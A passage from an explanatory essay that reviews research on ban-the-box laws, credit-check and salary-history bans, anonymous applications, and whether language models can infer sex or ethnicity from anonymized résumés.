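| Local government jobs only | −1.1 (2.0) | +3.8 (2.3) | −0.9 (1.3) |
| All state and local government jobs | −2.6 (3.0) | +5.8 (2.7) | −1.2 (1.5) |
| Private employers | +2.5 (2.5) | −2.8 (3.4) | −1.2 (1.8) |

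The first estimate matches Doleac and Hansen's. After March 2014 the sign reverses, and over the whole period the effect isn't statistically significant.

Kaestner and Wang trace the early loss to laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws appear to have cut Black men's employment by ten percentage points, but only about 2 percent of these men worked for a state. The effect was also close to zero in places with many state workers, where it should have been largest. Kaestner and Wang therefore think the early result is probably spurious, though they say they can't be certain.

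In the later period, laws covering all state and local government jobs appear to have raised employment by 5.8 points, which is equally odd because it exceeds the share of these men who worked in such jobs. Implausibly large estimates in both directions probably reflect noise or other changes in the same places.

Kaestner and Wang also ran the same analysis on disability, which ban-the-box laws shouldn't affect. Ten of their 45 estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The estimates overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this method produces false positives too often.

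Lower unemployment after 2014 could also explain the reversal, as Kaestner and Wang accept. Doleac and Hansen had already found smaller losses when unemployment was low.

Their estimate for the whole period doesn't show that the laws were harmless, either. It is a loss of 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the range within two standard errors runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 0.5. That range includes both zero and Doleac and Hansen's figure.

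### Why laws adopted at different times are hard to study

Cities and states adopted these laws over many years, which economists call *staggered adoption*. This gives researchers many before-and-after comparisons, but the standard regression also compares places that have just adopted a law with places that adopted one earlier, and these comparisons can be misleading.

Suppose City A adopts a law in 2008 and City B adopts one in 2012. In each city the law cuts Black men's employment by one percentage point in the first year, two in the second, and so on. Nothing else changes. The table shows the effect in each city, in percentage points.

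| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A (law from 2008) | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| City B (law from 2012) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Average employment falls by 1.5 points in City B and by 2 points in City A between the first two years and the last two. A researcher who uses City A as the comparison will conclude that City B's law raised employment by half a point, although the law did harm in both cities.

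The problem arises when a law's effect changes over time, and Doleac and Hansen estimate that the loss grew for years. When the loss grows, the error makes the harm look smaller, so it can't explain their finding. It might explain part of the gain that Kaestner and Wang found after 2014, because by then more than a third of these men already lived under a law, and their cities were part of the comparison. Newer methods avoid the problem by estimating how the effects of each group of laws change over time, but Kaestner and Wang judged that they had too little data to use them.

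Any such study also assumes that, without the laws, employment would have moved in parallel in the places that adopted them and the places that didn't. The adopting places were more urban and had more Black residents, and the years studied include the Great Recession. If Black men in such cities recovered more slowly for other reasons, the laws would wrongly appear responsible. Doleac and Hansen found no sign of diverging trends before the laws took effect. They also found a similar loss, 3.1 points, when they compared only places that eventually adopted a law. Kaestner and Wang reply that the estimates for earlier years are too imprecise, especially for Black and Hispanic men, to be very informative.

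Doleac and Hansen argue that the remaining biases mostly make the laws look better than they are. Places that pass them are probably already trying to help people with records find work, and the CPS leaves out prisoners, so a man who loses his job and goes to prison is no longer counted. Treating a whole metropolitan area as covered when only one of its cities has a law would also make any effect look smaller. These arguments assume that the estimate reflects a real effect.

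### Did people with records gain?

The most detailed evidence on whether people with records found more work comes from Seattle. Since November 2013, the city has barred public and private employers from asking about records until after an initial screening. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, linked criminal records and quarterly earnings for about 300,000 people whom Washington State had supervised in prison or on probation.

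People with felony convictions had a lot to gain from having their records hidden. Three years after a first conviction, they earned $831 less per quarter than they had three years before it, a drop of about 30 percent. People whose first criminal charge didn't lead to a conviction saw no such drop, which suggests that the conviction itself caused much of the loss.

Rose compared the Seattle area with other parts of the state, looking at all jobs held by people with records, at people recently released from incarceration, and at people on probation. None of the three comparisons showed a meaningful gain. The data on people released from incarceration could have revealed a change in employment of less than one percentage point. Kaestner and Wang object that only one city changed its law and there were few places to compare it with, so the results are probably less precise than they look.

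The simplest explanation is that employers ran the background check later and rejected the same people. Rose also suggests that people with records mostly apply where a conviction doesn't matter. After a conviction, workers moved out of retail and health care and into lower-paying jobs in restaurants and hotels. In a survey of 507 firms, 48 percent asked about convictions on the application form, but 59 percent said they disqualified no more than 5 percent of applicants because of a conviction. If people with records already avoid the strictest employers, taking the question off those employers' forms won't help them unless they start applying there.

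An earlier study, Jackson and Zhao (2017), found that a 2010 Massachusetts reform hurt the people it was meant to help. It compared people who had records at the time of the reform with people who would acquire one later. According to Rose, employment among those with records fell by 2.4 percentage points and their quarterly earnings by $300. Jackson and Zhao thought these workers might be holding out for better jobs. But the two groups were already diverging before the reform. Jackson and Zhao adjusted for this, but Kaestner and Wang still doubt that the comparison is valid.

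The economist Terry-Ann Craigie studied the laws using a national survey that asks young adults about their convictions. According to Kaestner and Wang, her 2020 article found that the laws raised the chance that a person with a conviction held a public job by four percentage points, or about 60 percent. In an earlier version, the increase in the odds was close to 40 percent, according to *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, from the Collateral Consequences Resource Center, an organization that studies the legal effects of convictions. Craigie found no significant effect on other kinds of job.

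An effect on public employment is more plausible than a large effect on private employment, since most of the laws applied to governments. But Sabia and colleagues point out that public employment among people with convictions may already have been trending differently in places that adopted the laws. Even if the estimate is right, only about one person in nine with a conviction held a public job after the laws.

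### What happened inside one employer

Weiss and colleagues had data from the University of Texas Medical Branch on 22,946 applications, all from people who had received a conditional offer. If dropping the question about criminal records in 2014 had helped people with records, they should have received a larger share of offers afterward.

Over the whole period, 6.7 percent of the people with offers had a record. If the policy had raised the chance of an offer for people with records by half, that share would have risen to about 10 percent. Weiss and colleagues estimated that it fell by half a point, which could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error allows a rise of at most about one point. For people with drunk-driving convictions, the fall was 1.2 points.

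Weiss and colleagues doubt that managers were secretly asking about records, because the offenses whose share fell most weren't always the ones managers disliked most when they could see records. They think managers may have relied more on personality traits that go with certain offenses. Hiring jumped in the month before the policy began, which suggests managers wanted to fill jobs while they could still see records.

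The hospital had also restricted the reasons for withdrawing an offer after the background check. People with records were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to start work after a conditional offer, and the new rules didn't significantly change that gap.

Because the study had no comparison group, the before-and-after change could have had another cause. Weiss and colleagues allowed for the number of applicants per job and how busy local hospitals were, but they had no data on applicants who never got an offer. They also had no data on race, so they couldn't tell whether managers had begun to turn away Black applicants.

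### High-crime neighborhoods and higher requirements

Shoag and Veuger (2021), in *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods*, reported the most favorable results. They had no data on individuals' records, so they studied neighborhoods where many residents were likely to have a criminal record. They found that the laws raised employment there by up to 4 percent.

The 2016 draft *Banning the Box* ranked neighborhoods by assaults and murders around the year 2000, then compared employment in the most violent quarter with employment in the other neighborhoods of the same city, before and after a ban-the-box law. The largest gain was in government jobs, at 12 percent. Residents of violent neighborhoods also became more likely to commute to places with a law, which makes a general recovery in those neighborhoods a less likely explanation for the result.

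Kaestner and Wang think the gain is too large to be credible, because only some residents of a violent neighborhood have a record. If one worker in ten had one, and nobody else's employment changed, a 3.5 percent rise in total employment would require a 35 percent rise among workers with records.

Shoag and Veuger's draft and Doleac and Hansen's study conflict less than their main findings suggest. Shoag and Veuger estimated that Black men of all working ages gained about 3 percent in employment, using the ACS data that Doleac and Hansen distrust. They also combined an early version of Doleac and Hansen's estimates across age and education groups, which implied a gain of 1 to 2 percent for Black men overall. Both studies are therefore compatible with young Black men losing jobs while older Black men gain them.

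In the same draft, Shoag and Veuger also analyzed 74 million online job advertisements from 2007 to 2013. After a law took effect, the share of advertisements requiring some experience rose by one to two percentage points, from 38 percent, and the share requiring a college degree rose by up to 1.5 points, from 14 percent. Average required experience rose by only about two weeks.

Economists call this *upskilling*. The changes are small, but they are evidence that employers who lose one piece of information look for others. Upskilling would most hurt applicants with thin résumés, with or without a record. It doesn't easily explain another of the draft's findings, that Black women's employment fell by about 2 percent. They were about twice as likely as Black men to have a degree, so higher requirements should have favored them. It seems more likely that some employers hired Black men in their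 place.

Shoag and Veuger also found that employers in states with a law ran 0.16 fewer background checks per new hire, compared with an average of 0.26. A fall of more than half is hard to attribute to laws that mostly covered government jobs and usually allowed a check later on. If employers did give up checks on that scale, many people with records would have passed screening.

### From callbacks to jobs

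The size of the callback effect gives some idea of how much the laws could have reduced young Black men's employment. At the stores that removed the question, Agan and Starr estimated that callbacks to Black applicants fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about 18 percent, though the true figure could be zero. About 5 in 100 young Black men worked for state and local governments. If those employers cut their hiring of these men by the same proportion, the group's employment would fall by less than one percentage point, even if nobody who was turned away found other work. Surveys as small as the CPS can't reliably detect a loss of that size.

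Laws that cover private employers could have a larger effect. Only 37 percent of the applications in the experiment had asked about records, so an 18 percent fall in hiring at those firms would reduce overall hiring by 6 or 7 percent. That would lower young Black men's employment by four or five percentage points if the men turned away found no other work, and by less if some did. Kaestner and Wang estimate that private-employer laws lowered it by 1.2 points over the whole period, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. There is good evidence that the racial gap in callbacks widened at the stores in one experiment, but nobody has yet established whether the laws reduced young Black men's employment.

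## What happened when employers lost or gained other information

If employers use race to guess at criminal records they can't see, they probably use it to guess at other missing information too. Personality tests and drug tests have given employers more information about applicants, while bans on credit checks and salary questions have taken some away. Recruiters in several countries have also tried screening applications without names.

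### Personality tests and drug tests

Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced managers' informal screening with a personality test over the course of a year. The test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on it. Critics had expected testing to reduce minority hiring because minority applicants tend to score lower on standardized tests. The median new worker also stayed in the job at least 10 percent longer, and the improvement was as large for minority workers as for others.

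Autor and Scarborough think the most plausible explanation is that neither the managers nor the test was biased. The managers already had roughly the right impression of each group, so they learned nothing new from minority applicants' lower average score, but the individual scores helped them choose better people within each group. If managers had been overrating minority applicants, the test would have reduced minority hiring. The study is good evidence that a test on which a group does worse need not reduce that group's hiring, but it covers only one chain, and managers elsewhere may have less accurate impressions.

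Drug tests seem to have corrected hiring managers' mistaken belief that Black people were more likely than white people to use illegal drugs. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Results Are In* (2013), managers held this belief although 12 percent of African Americans and 13 percent of white people reported using illegal drugs in a national survey. Without a test, an employer who believed this would avoid Black applicants who don't use drugs.

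*Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2014) compares states that encouraged employers to test for drugs with states that discouraged testing or did little. After a state encouraged testing, Black employment in industries that test rose by 7 to 30 percent, and Black workers' relative wages there rose by 1.4 to 13 percent. Low-skilled Black men gained the most. The ranges are wide, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Wozniak also found signs that employers without tests hired white women instead of Black workers.

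Wozniak told the news site Mic that Black men's overall employment rate stayed the same in states that encouraged testing, but that they moved into better jobs. Firms that test tend to be larger and to pay more.

Since Black and white people report similar rates of drug use, telling employers the true rates might have helped too.

### Easier access to criminal records

Before most ban-the-box laws existed, *Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers* (Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, 2006) found that employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire Black workers, especially men. The employers chose whether to check, so something else about them could explain the difference. For example, large firms might both run more checks and recruit more widely. But the link was stronger among employers who said they were unwilling to hire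 people with records. The theory predicts this, because those employers have the most reason to guess who has a record when they can't check.

Finlay (2009), in *Effect of Employer Access to Criminal History Data*, studied what happened when states put criminal records online, using the national survey that Agan and Starr later used for their conviction rates. People with records did worse in the labor market once employers could look them up. People from groups with high offending rates who had no record themselves did somewhat better, as the theory predicts, but the gain could easily have been due to chance. Finlay warned that the survey covered few years and that its young participants were still gaining education and experience. Later work with fourteen rounds of the survey found significantly better outcomes for people without records in these groups.

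The harm to people with records was clear from the start, but the benefit to others took longer to detect. A policy that opens records therefore harms a definite group and gives a small benefit to each member of a much larger one.

Some states have tried adding good news to a record instead of hiding it. In Ohio, people with convictions can apply for a *certificate of relief*. Leasure and Andersen (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Certificates of Relief as Collateral Consequence Relief Mechanisms*, explain that such certificates lift some bans on occupational licenses, limit employers' liability if someone sues them for negligent hiring, and aim to make employers judge each holder individually. In a test of callbacks, Leasure and Andersen found that certificate holders were nearly as likely as applicants with clean records to get an interview or an offer, according to the Collateral Consequences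 Resource Center's *How effective are judicial certificates in relieving collateral consequences?*

If that result holds up, certificates help people with records without giving employers a reason to guess about other applicants. But it comes from one experiment in one state, and it doesn't show why the certificate worked. Employers may have trusted the court's judgment or liked the protection from lawsuits.

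Employers also respond to more than information about conduct. In an experiment that researchers described on the labor-law blog OnLabor, personnel managers assessed hypothetical applicants whose files contained evidence of illegal drug use from a criminal background check, social media posts, or both. Managers were more reluctant to hire when a criminal record was one of the sources. If employers used records only to learn what people had done, the source should have mattered much less. Some of the penalty therefore seems to be stigma, which more accurate information about behavior wouldn't remove.

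### Bans on credit checks

Several American states have stopped most employers from checking applicants' credit reports. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans lowered Black job-seekers' chance of finding work by 3 percentage points, although supporters had expected Black Americans, who have poorer credit on average, to benefit. Black workers hired under the bans were also 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. The rise in job losses suggests that employers were choosing less well, which is hard to explain if they had used credit reports only as a cover for prejudice.

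Bartik and Nelson argue that the harm to a group from removing information depends on how precise that information is compared with the employer's other information about the group, and not necessarily on the group's average. They estimate that interviews and other screening tools are less reliable for Black applicants, so credit reports matter more for those applicants.

An example based on Aigner and Cain's model shows how this works. Suppose two groups both have an average productivity of 60, with a variance of 100. Credit reports are equally reliable for both groups, with a noise variance of 100. Interviews have a noise variance of 25 for Group A and 400 for Group B. With two signals, the weight on the individual evidence becomes

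γ = (1/interview noise + 1/credit noise) / (1/100 + 1/interview noise + 1/credit noise).

A ban removes the credit terms. The employer's estimates have a variance of 100γ, so they cluster more tightly around 60 when γ is lower. The employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 70.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| γ with credit reports | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| γ without credit reports | 0.80 | 0.20 |
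| Hired per 1,000 applicants, with reports | 137 | 90 |
| Hired per 1,000 applicants, without reports | 132 | 13 |

The ban barely affects Group A, because the employer already learns most of what it needs to know from interviews. In Group B, the ban leaves strong applicants with almost no way to stand out. The groups are equally productive and their credit reports are equally informative, so the difference comes entirely from how informative the interviews are.

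Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* looked at neighborhoods instead of individuals. After a ban on employer credit checks, employment rose in the areas with the lowest average credit scores, below 620. It fell relative to other areas where scores averaged between 630 and 650, according to a Cato Institute brief on the study. People just above the bottom may have lost the advantage of a slightly better score, as applicants with clean records can under ban the box. Employment in finance, which the bans usually exempt, didn't change, so a general recovery in poor areas is a less likely explanation.

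Clifford and Shoag also found that a larger share of jobs in low-score areas began to require a college degree or previous experience. On balance, Black workers, workers under 22 and people with mid-to-low scores did worse relative to others, though they may not have lost jobs. Shoag and Veuger found the same increase in these requirements after ban-the-box laws.

The two studies agree about Black workers despite using different methods, so the evidence of harm is stronger here than for ban the box. But both rely on a limited number of state laws, and the states that passed them may have differed from other states in other ways. Clifford and Shoag mention earlier research in which credit scores didn't predict job performance. That fits poorly with Bartik and Nelson's finding that employers chose worse workers without credit reports, unless the reports contain useful information that the scores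 leave out.

### Silence about past pay

Some states bar employers from asking applicants about their past pay, because a woman who was underpaid in her last job may otherwise be underpaid in the next one. Applicants can usually still volunteer the figure, which can undo much of the protection.

Suppose three equally experienced applicants earned $60,000, $50,000 and $40,000. If nobody mentions pay, the recruiter assumes that each earned $50,000. The first applicant gains by disclosing. The recruiter then assumes that the two silent applicants earned $45,000 on average, so the second discloses too. The recruiter now knows, without asking, that the third earned $40,000. Economists call this *unraveling*.

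In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) had hundreds of recruiters evaluate more than 2,000 job applications. They randomly varied whether the form asked about salary and what the applicant disclosed. Recruiters offered more to applicants who disclosed higher pay, and the effect was similar for men and women. Recruiters had a lower opinion of the quality and bargaining position of applicants who didn't disclose their pay, but they penalized women less than men for this. They may have thought women had other reasons for not discussing pay.

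In a 2023 draft, Agan and colleagues emphasized a different contrast, reporting that men who disclosed their pay got higher offers but fewer callbacks. The penalty for not disclosing pay appears in both versions, so it is better established than the differences between the sexes.

Salary-history bans may help women despite unraveling. Benjamin Hansen and Drew McNichols (2020) found that the pay gap between men and women narrowed after California adopted one. An applicant who stays silent is at some disadvantage, but a smaller one than an applicant whose low salary the recruiter knows. Unraveling could also happen under ban the box if applicants with clean records began to mention them, which would help those applicants and make employers think less of those who stayed silent.

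### Applications without names

Anonymous applications are closer to a blind model than to ban the box, because they hide the applicant's group. In the best-known trial, the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon worked with the French public employment service. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, the service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 62 percent, about 1,000 firms, agreed. For each vacancy, an agent chose suitable applicants. The researchers then randomly assigned the vacancy to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details.

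Minority candidates did worse when the résumés were anonymous. With ordinary résumés, they were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview, and with anonymous ones they were 13 points less likely. The hiring gap widened by 3.7 points.

Much of this is due to which firms volunteered. Before the trial, the volunteers had been more likely than the firms that declined to interview and hire minority candidates, and they had paid less attention to problems such as interrupted work histories when considering those candidates. A recruiter who knows that an applicant grew up in a poor immigrant neighborhood may excuse a year without work. Without the name and address, the same year looks like a sign of unreliability. Career breaks can mislead a blind model in the same way.

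IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of the European trials, suggests another reason, which is that recruiters could still infer an applicant's neighborhood from the schools on the résumé, and ethnicity from the languages. But this would at most explain why the gap persisted. For the gap to grow, recruiters must have lost information that had been helping minority candidates.

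The French government abandoned the policy in 2015. That was a reasonable response to the trial, but participation was voluntary, so the trial provides little evidence about what would have happened at the firms that declined.

In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) studied a Helsinki city program that ran from February to December 2020 and covered 13 job titles, including secretaries, planners and youth workers. Managers had to choose whom to interview from summaries without names, addresses, ages, language skills or schools, and saw the full applications only afterward. Kanninen and colleagues compared these jobs with the city's other jobs, before and during the pilot.

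Across the city's jobs, 8 percent of applicants with Finnish names and 4 percent of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview. In the pilot jobs, the chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names rose by about 5 percentage points relative to applicants with Finnish names, enough to close the gap. Their chances of being hired rose by at least as much. Hires from the pilot jobs earned about the same as other hires and stayed about as long, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference either way.

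The pilot was small, with 99 openings, 2,773 applicants and 62 hires. About 7 percent of applicants, or roughly 200 people, had foreign-sounding names, so a 5-point change amounts to about ten of them. The city could confirm that it had hidden identities in only 44 percent of the openings. If those openings produced the whole effect, the change there would have to be about 11 points, much larger than the original gap. Managers in the other openings may have changed their behavior because they knew about the pilot, and some of those openings may have been anonymous without a record of it. Data on final hires were also missing more often for the pilot jobs. The Helsinki pilot is therefore encouraging but far from conclusive evidence for a compulsory policy.

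When the city made anonymity voluntary in 2021, the managers who chose it were younger and more often male and Finnish-speaking than the rest. Kanninen and colleagues couldn't tell whether these managers were more or less inclined to discriminate, but the differences support the idea that volunteers in France weren't typical employers.

### What recruiters were doing before

The other trials suggest that hiding names removes whatever effect the names had, whether it helped or hurt applicants. In Germany, eight organizations voluntarily tried anonymous applications for a year from late 2010. According to IZA World of Labor, the results depended on whether an organization had previously discriminated against a group, favored it or treated everyone alike. At a European economic research institute that was trying to hire more women, anonymous screening lowered women's callback rate because recruiters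 could no longer favor them.

Australian public servants also favored the groups that anonymity was meant to protect. *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), by the Australian government's behavioral economics team, reports an exercise in which more than 2,000 of them shortlisted fictitious candidates. Those who saw names were about 3 percent more likely to choose the female candidates than those who didn't, and they also favored minority candidates. They might have chosen differently in a real competition, where they would have had to work with the person they chose.

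Anonymous applications had mixed results in Gothenburg, Sweden, where some districts used them between 2004 and 2006 and another served as a comparison. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) found that women and people of non-Western origin both became more likely to get an interview. Women also received more offers, but non-Western applicants did not. Employers may have rejected non-Western applicants after meeting them, but Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, cautions that the data are too uncertain to establish a backlash at the interview. In a Dutch city, minority and majority candidates received job offers at similar rates whether or not their applications showed names.

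A firm can therefore start to judge whether anonymity would help by comparing how its recruiters treat similar applicants from different groups when names are visible. A law requiring anonymity at every firm would help applicants at firms that discriminate against their group and hurt them at firms that favor it, so its overall effect depends on which kind of firm is more common. Correspondence studies in many countries find that discrimination against minorities is more common, which makes the Helsinki result a better guide to a general policy than the French one, even though the Helsinki study had a small sample.

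### The orchestra screen

Many people cite orchestras as proof that hiding identity works. From the 1970s, American orchestras increasingly put a screen between the musician and the jury, and women's share of the players rose. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used records of auditions with and without screens to estimate that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by about half.

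In the raw figures, however, women did worse on average behind screens than in open rounds. Goldin and Rouse thought that screens had encouraged more women to audition, including some weaker ones. They therefore compared the same musicians in both kinds of audition, which is sensible but leaves a small sample. They acknowledged that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that screens appeared to hurt women's chances in the semifinals.

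In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman separately criticized the study. Gelman argued that its data were too noisy to support the large effects that made it famous. Their criticism is fair, but a noisy estimate doesn't show that screens made no difference. Orchestras are also an unusually favorable case, because the jury hears the musician do the actual job. A recruiter reading a warehouse worker's form doesn't see the applicant work, and so has much less to judge by once the name is hidden.

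### Who applies

Hiding identity can also change who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which some participants acted as recruiters and others as candidates for a coding task. When the résumés hid gender and age, candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the task applied more often. Goldin and Rouse use the same response to explain the raw audition figures.

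In Helsinki, jobs advertised as anonymous attracted more applications, and the share from women rose by about 6 percentage points. Recruiters were no more likely to choose a woman who applied. The share from people with foreign-sounding names fell by about 3 points, a change that could be due to chance. Kanninen and colleagues suggest that these applicants may see anonymous hiring as a sign that the employer has hired few people like them.

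## Can a hiring model reconstruct what was removed?

Recruiters can sometimes guess an applicant's background from an anonymous résumé. Models can too, and they can combine clues that a recruiter wouldn't notice. In experiments, models' success at recovering a removed attribute ranges from perfect to no better than chance, depending mostly on which clues the résumés contain.

### How a removed attribute comes back

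Sometimes a single feature reveals what was removed. A résumé that mentions a sorority almost certainly belongs to a woman. Clues this strong are easy to spot, so a vendor can delete them along with the name.

Weak clues are harder to deal with because they add up. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, and a certain hobby appears 1.5 times as often on women's résumés as on men's. An applicant who lists it has a 60 percent chance of being a woman, which is slightly better than guessing. If a résumé contains five such clues, and they are independent within each gender, the odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88 percent chance that the applicant is a woman. Real clues overlap, so they add up more slowly, but a résumé has hundreds of words that could be clues.

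Older screening models learned such clues from a firm's past applications, so a clue had to appear fairly often to matter. A language model already associates many activities with particular groups because it learned from a huge amount of general text. It may connect drawing kolam, a kind of floor pattern, with Tamil women even if only one applicant mentions it.

### Measuring reconstruction

Researchers usually train a separate classifier to predict the removed attribute from the remaining data, then compare its accuracy with chance on people who weren't in its training data. If half of these people are women, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. But if 70 percent are men, always answering "man" is right 70 percent of the time, so a classifier with 70 percent accuracy would be no better than that.

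AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the employment data that Ceccon and colleagues used for their experiment on false labels, the AUC for race was 0.68. In their income data, the AUC for sex was 0.93, and in a collection of chest X-rays it was 0.998.

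Testing whether a model can reconstruct a removed attribute requires people's true attributes, which some vendors never collect. A low score shows only that one classifier failed, and a better one might succeed. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used a collection of 709,000 real résumés from eight American IT firms. They removed names, hobbies and words such as "waitress", and compared men and women with similar skills and experience. A simple classifier based on word counts still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75, and a stronger one that took account of context reached 0.82.

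### Amazon's tool and the biographies

The best-known case is a résumé-scoring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the tool gave applicants one to five stars. Sex was not among its inputs, but it learned from past hiring data in which men were more likely to be hired.

According to the Reuters report, the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the tool treat the women-related terms as neutral. Privacy International recounts that the company still abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The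 account relies on unnamed people familiar with the project, so outsiders can't check it, but it fits the difference between strong clues such as "women's", which Amazon could neutralize, and weak ones such as verbs that men use slightly more often, which it couldn't list in full.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem using 397,340 online biographies. They deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr", then trained classifiers to predict each person's sex from the remaining text. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the classifiers were right 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time.

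De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained models to predict people's occupations, as recruiting software might. With names and pronouns included, one model recognized 71 percent of male surgeons but 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test but 11.6 percent of those the model recognized. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed such gaps without making the models noticeably less accurate. But some gaps remained large, and they still tended to hurt whichever sex was the minority in an occupation. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury can still infer a musician's sex from the sound of their shoes.

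### Clues that applicants leave in

Firms now often screen applicants with general-purpose language models, and several 2026 experiments tested what these models can infer from anonymous résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write a suitable résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of every résumé, 4,000 in all, which differed only in an added short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or white.

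Tan and colleagues asked language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and sex. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. Human volunteers did about as well. The researchers encouraged guessing by telling the models to rely on stereotypes and to answer "unsure" only if a résumé had no clues.

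Tan and colleagues removed clues one category at a time and retested one of the models to see which clues mattered. The score for ethnicity was still about 0.97 with only the language line left, but fell to 0.130 without that line. Languages revealed nothing about sex. The score for sex was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

This doesn't show that deleting the language line would hide ethnicity, because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last and so never tested the other clues without them. Chen and Xiao (2026) did, in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all, every one of which listed English as the only language. Most versions included a passage about community activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian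 or Vietnamese background.

The models named the intended group 75.7 percent of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the best model was right 69 percent of the time and the worst 8.6 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing at random among the five groups. The average depends on how many résumés of each kind Chen and Xiao wrote, so the results for each kind are more informative. Deleting the language line clearly isn't enough to hide an applicant's group when applicants write openly about their community, but it may largely hide it when they don't.

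### Clues that the software adds

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which can add new clues to the removed features. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 real profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, which were male or female and German or Turkish. They had each language model write a résumé for each of the 1,200 pairs, then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms.

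A simple classifier could still predict whether the writing model had been given a male or a female name, with 82.5 percent accuracy for ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7 percent for Gemini's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral German word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used the gendered words *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into a single neutral form. Merging them hid the word's gender, but the résumé still showed that the model had used one of them instead of *Fachkraft*.

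The same method barely detected ethnicity, with an accuracy of 50 percent for ChatGPT's résumés and 52.1 percent for Gemini's. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out when they ask a language model for help, which would remove the source of this leak.

### Why the experiments disagree

Recovery of ethnicity ranges from near-perfect in Singapore to almost none in Germany. The scores below use different scales, so they are only roughly comparable.

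| Experiment | Where the clues came from | Recovery of ethnicity | Recovery of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, Singapore | Languages, activities and hobbies that the researchers added | F1 of 0.925 to 0.997 | F1 of 0.911 to 0.980 |
| Chen and Xiao, Sydney | Passages that the researchers wrote, with language held the same | 8.6 to 100 percent correct, depending on the clues and the model | Not tested |
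| Leininger and colleagues, Germany | Wording that a language model chose after seeing a name | 50 to 57 percent correct | 62 to 88 percent correct |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment put into the résumés. The German experiment paired every name with the same profiles, so Turkish-named and German-named applicants had the same skills, interests and preferences. Real applicants with Turkish backgrounds might list Turkish as a language or mention a Turkish cultural association. So although the models worded résumés much the same for Turkish and German names, real German résumés could still reveal ethnicity after being anonymized.

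How much a model can infer also depends on the country. Singapore's main ethnic groups have different traditional languages, so a résumé listing "English, Tamil" is nearly enough to identify the applicant's ethnic group. A list of languages would reveal less about race in the United States, where most Black and white applicants speak English at home. German has many gendered words for occupations, so more of a writer's word choices can reveal a person's sex.

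Tan and colleagues, and Chen and Xiao, also invented their clues and meant most of them to be recognizable. Real documents are usually less revealing. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) replaced the names and pronouns in letters for applicants to a medical residency program with female ones. Models then identified the applicant's sex 63 percent of the time, and 60 percent after the researchers also removed the most telling words. Parasurama and Sedoc's AUC of 0.82 is probably the best guide to how well sex can be inferred from real résumés, although it comes from one industry and from a classifier much weaker than current language models.

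### Deleting the proxies too

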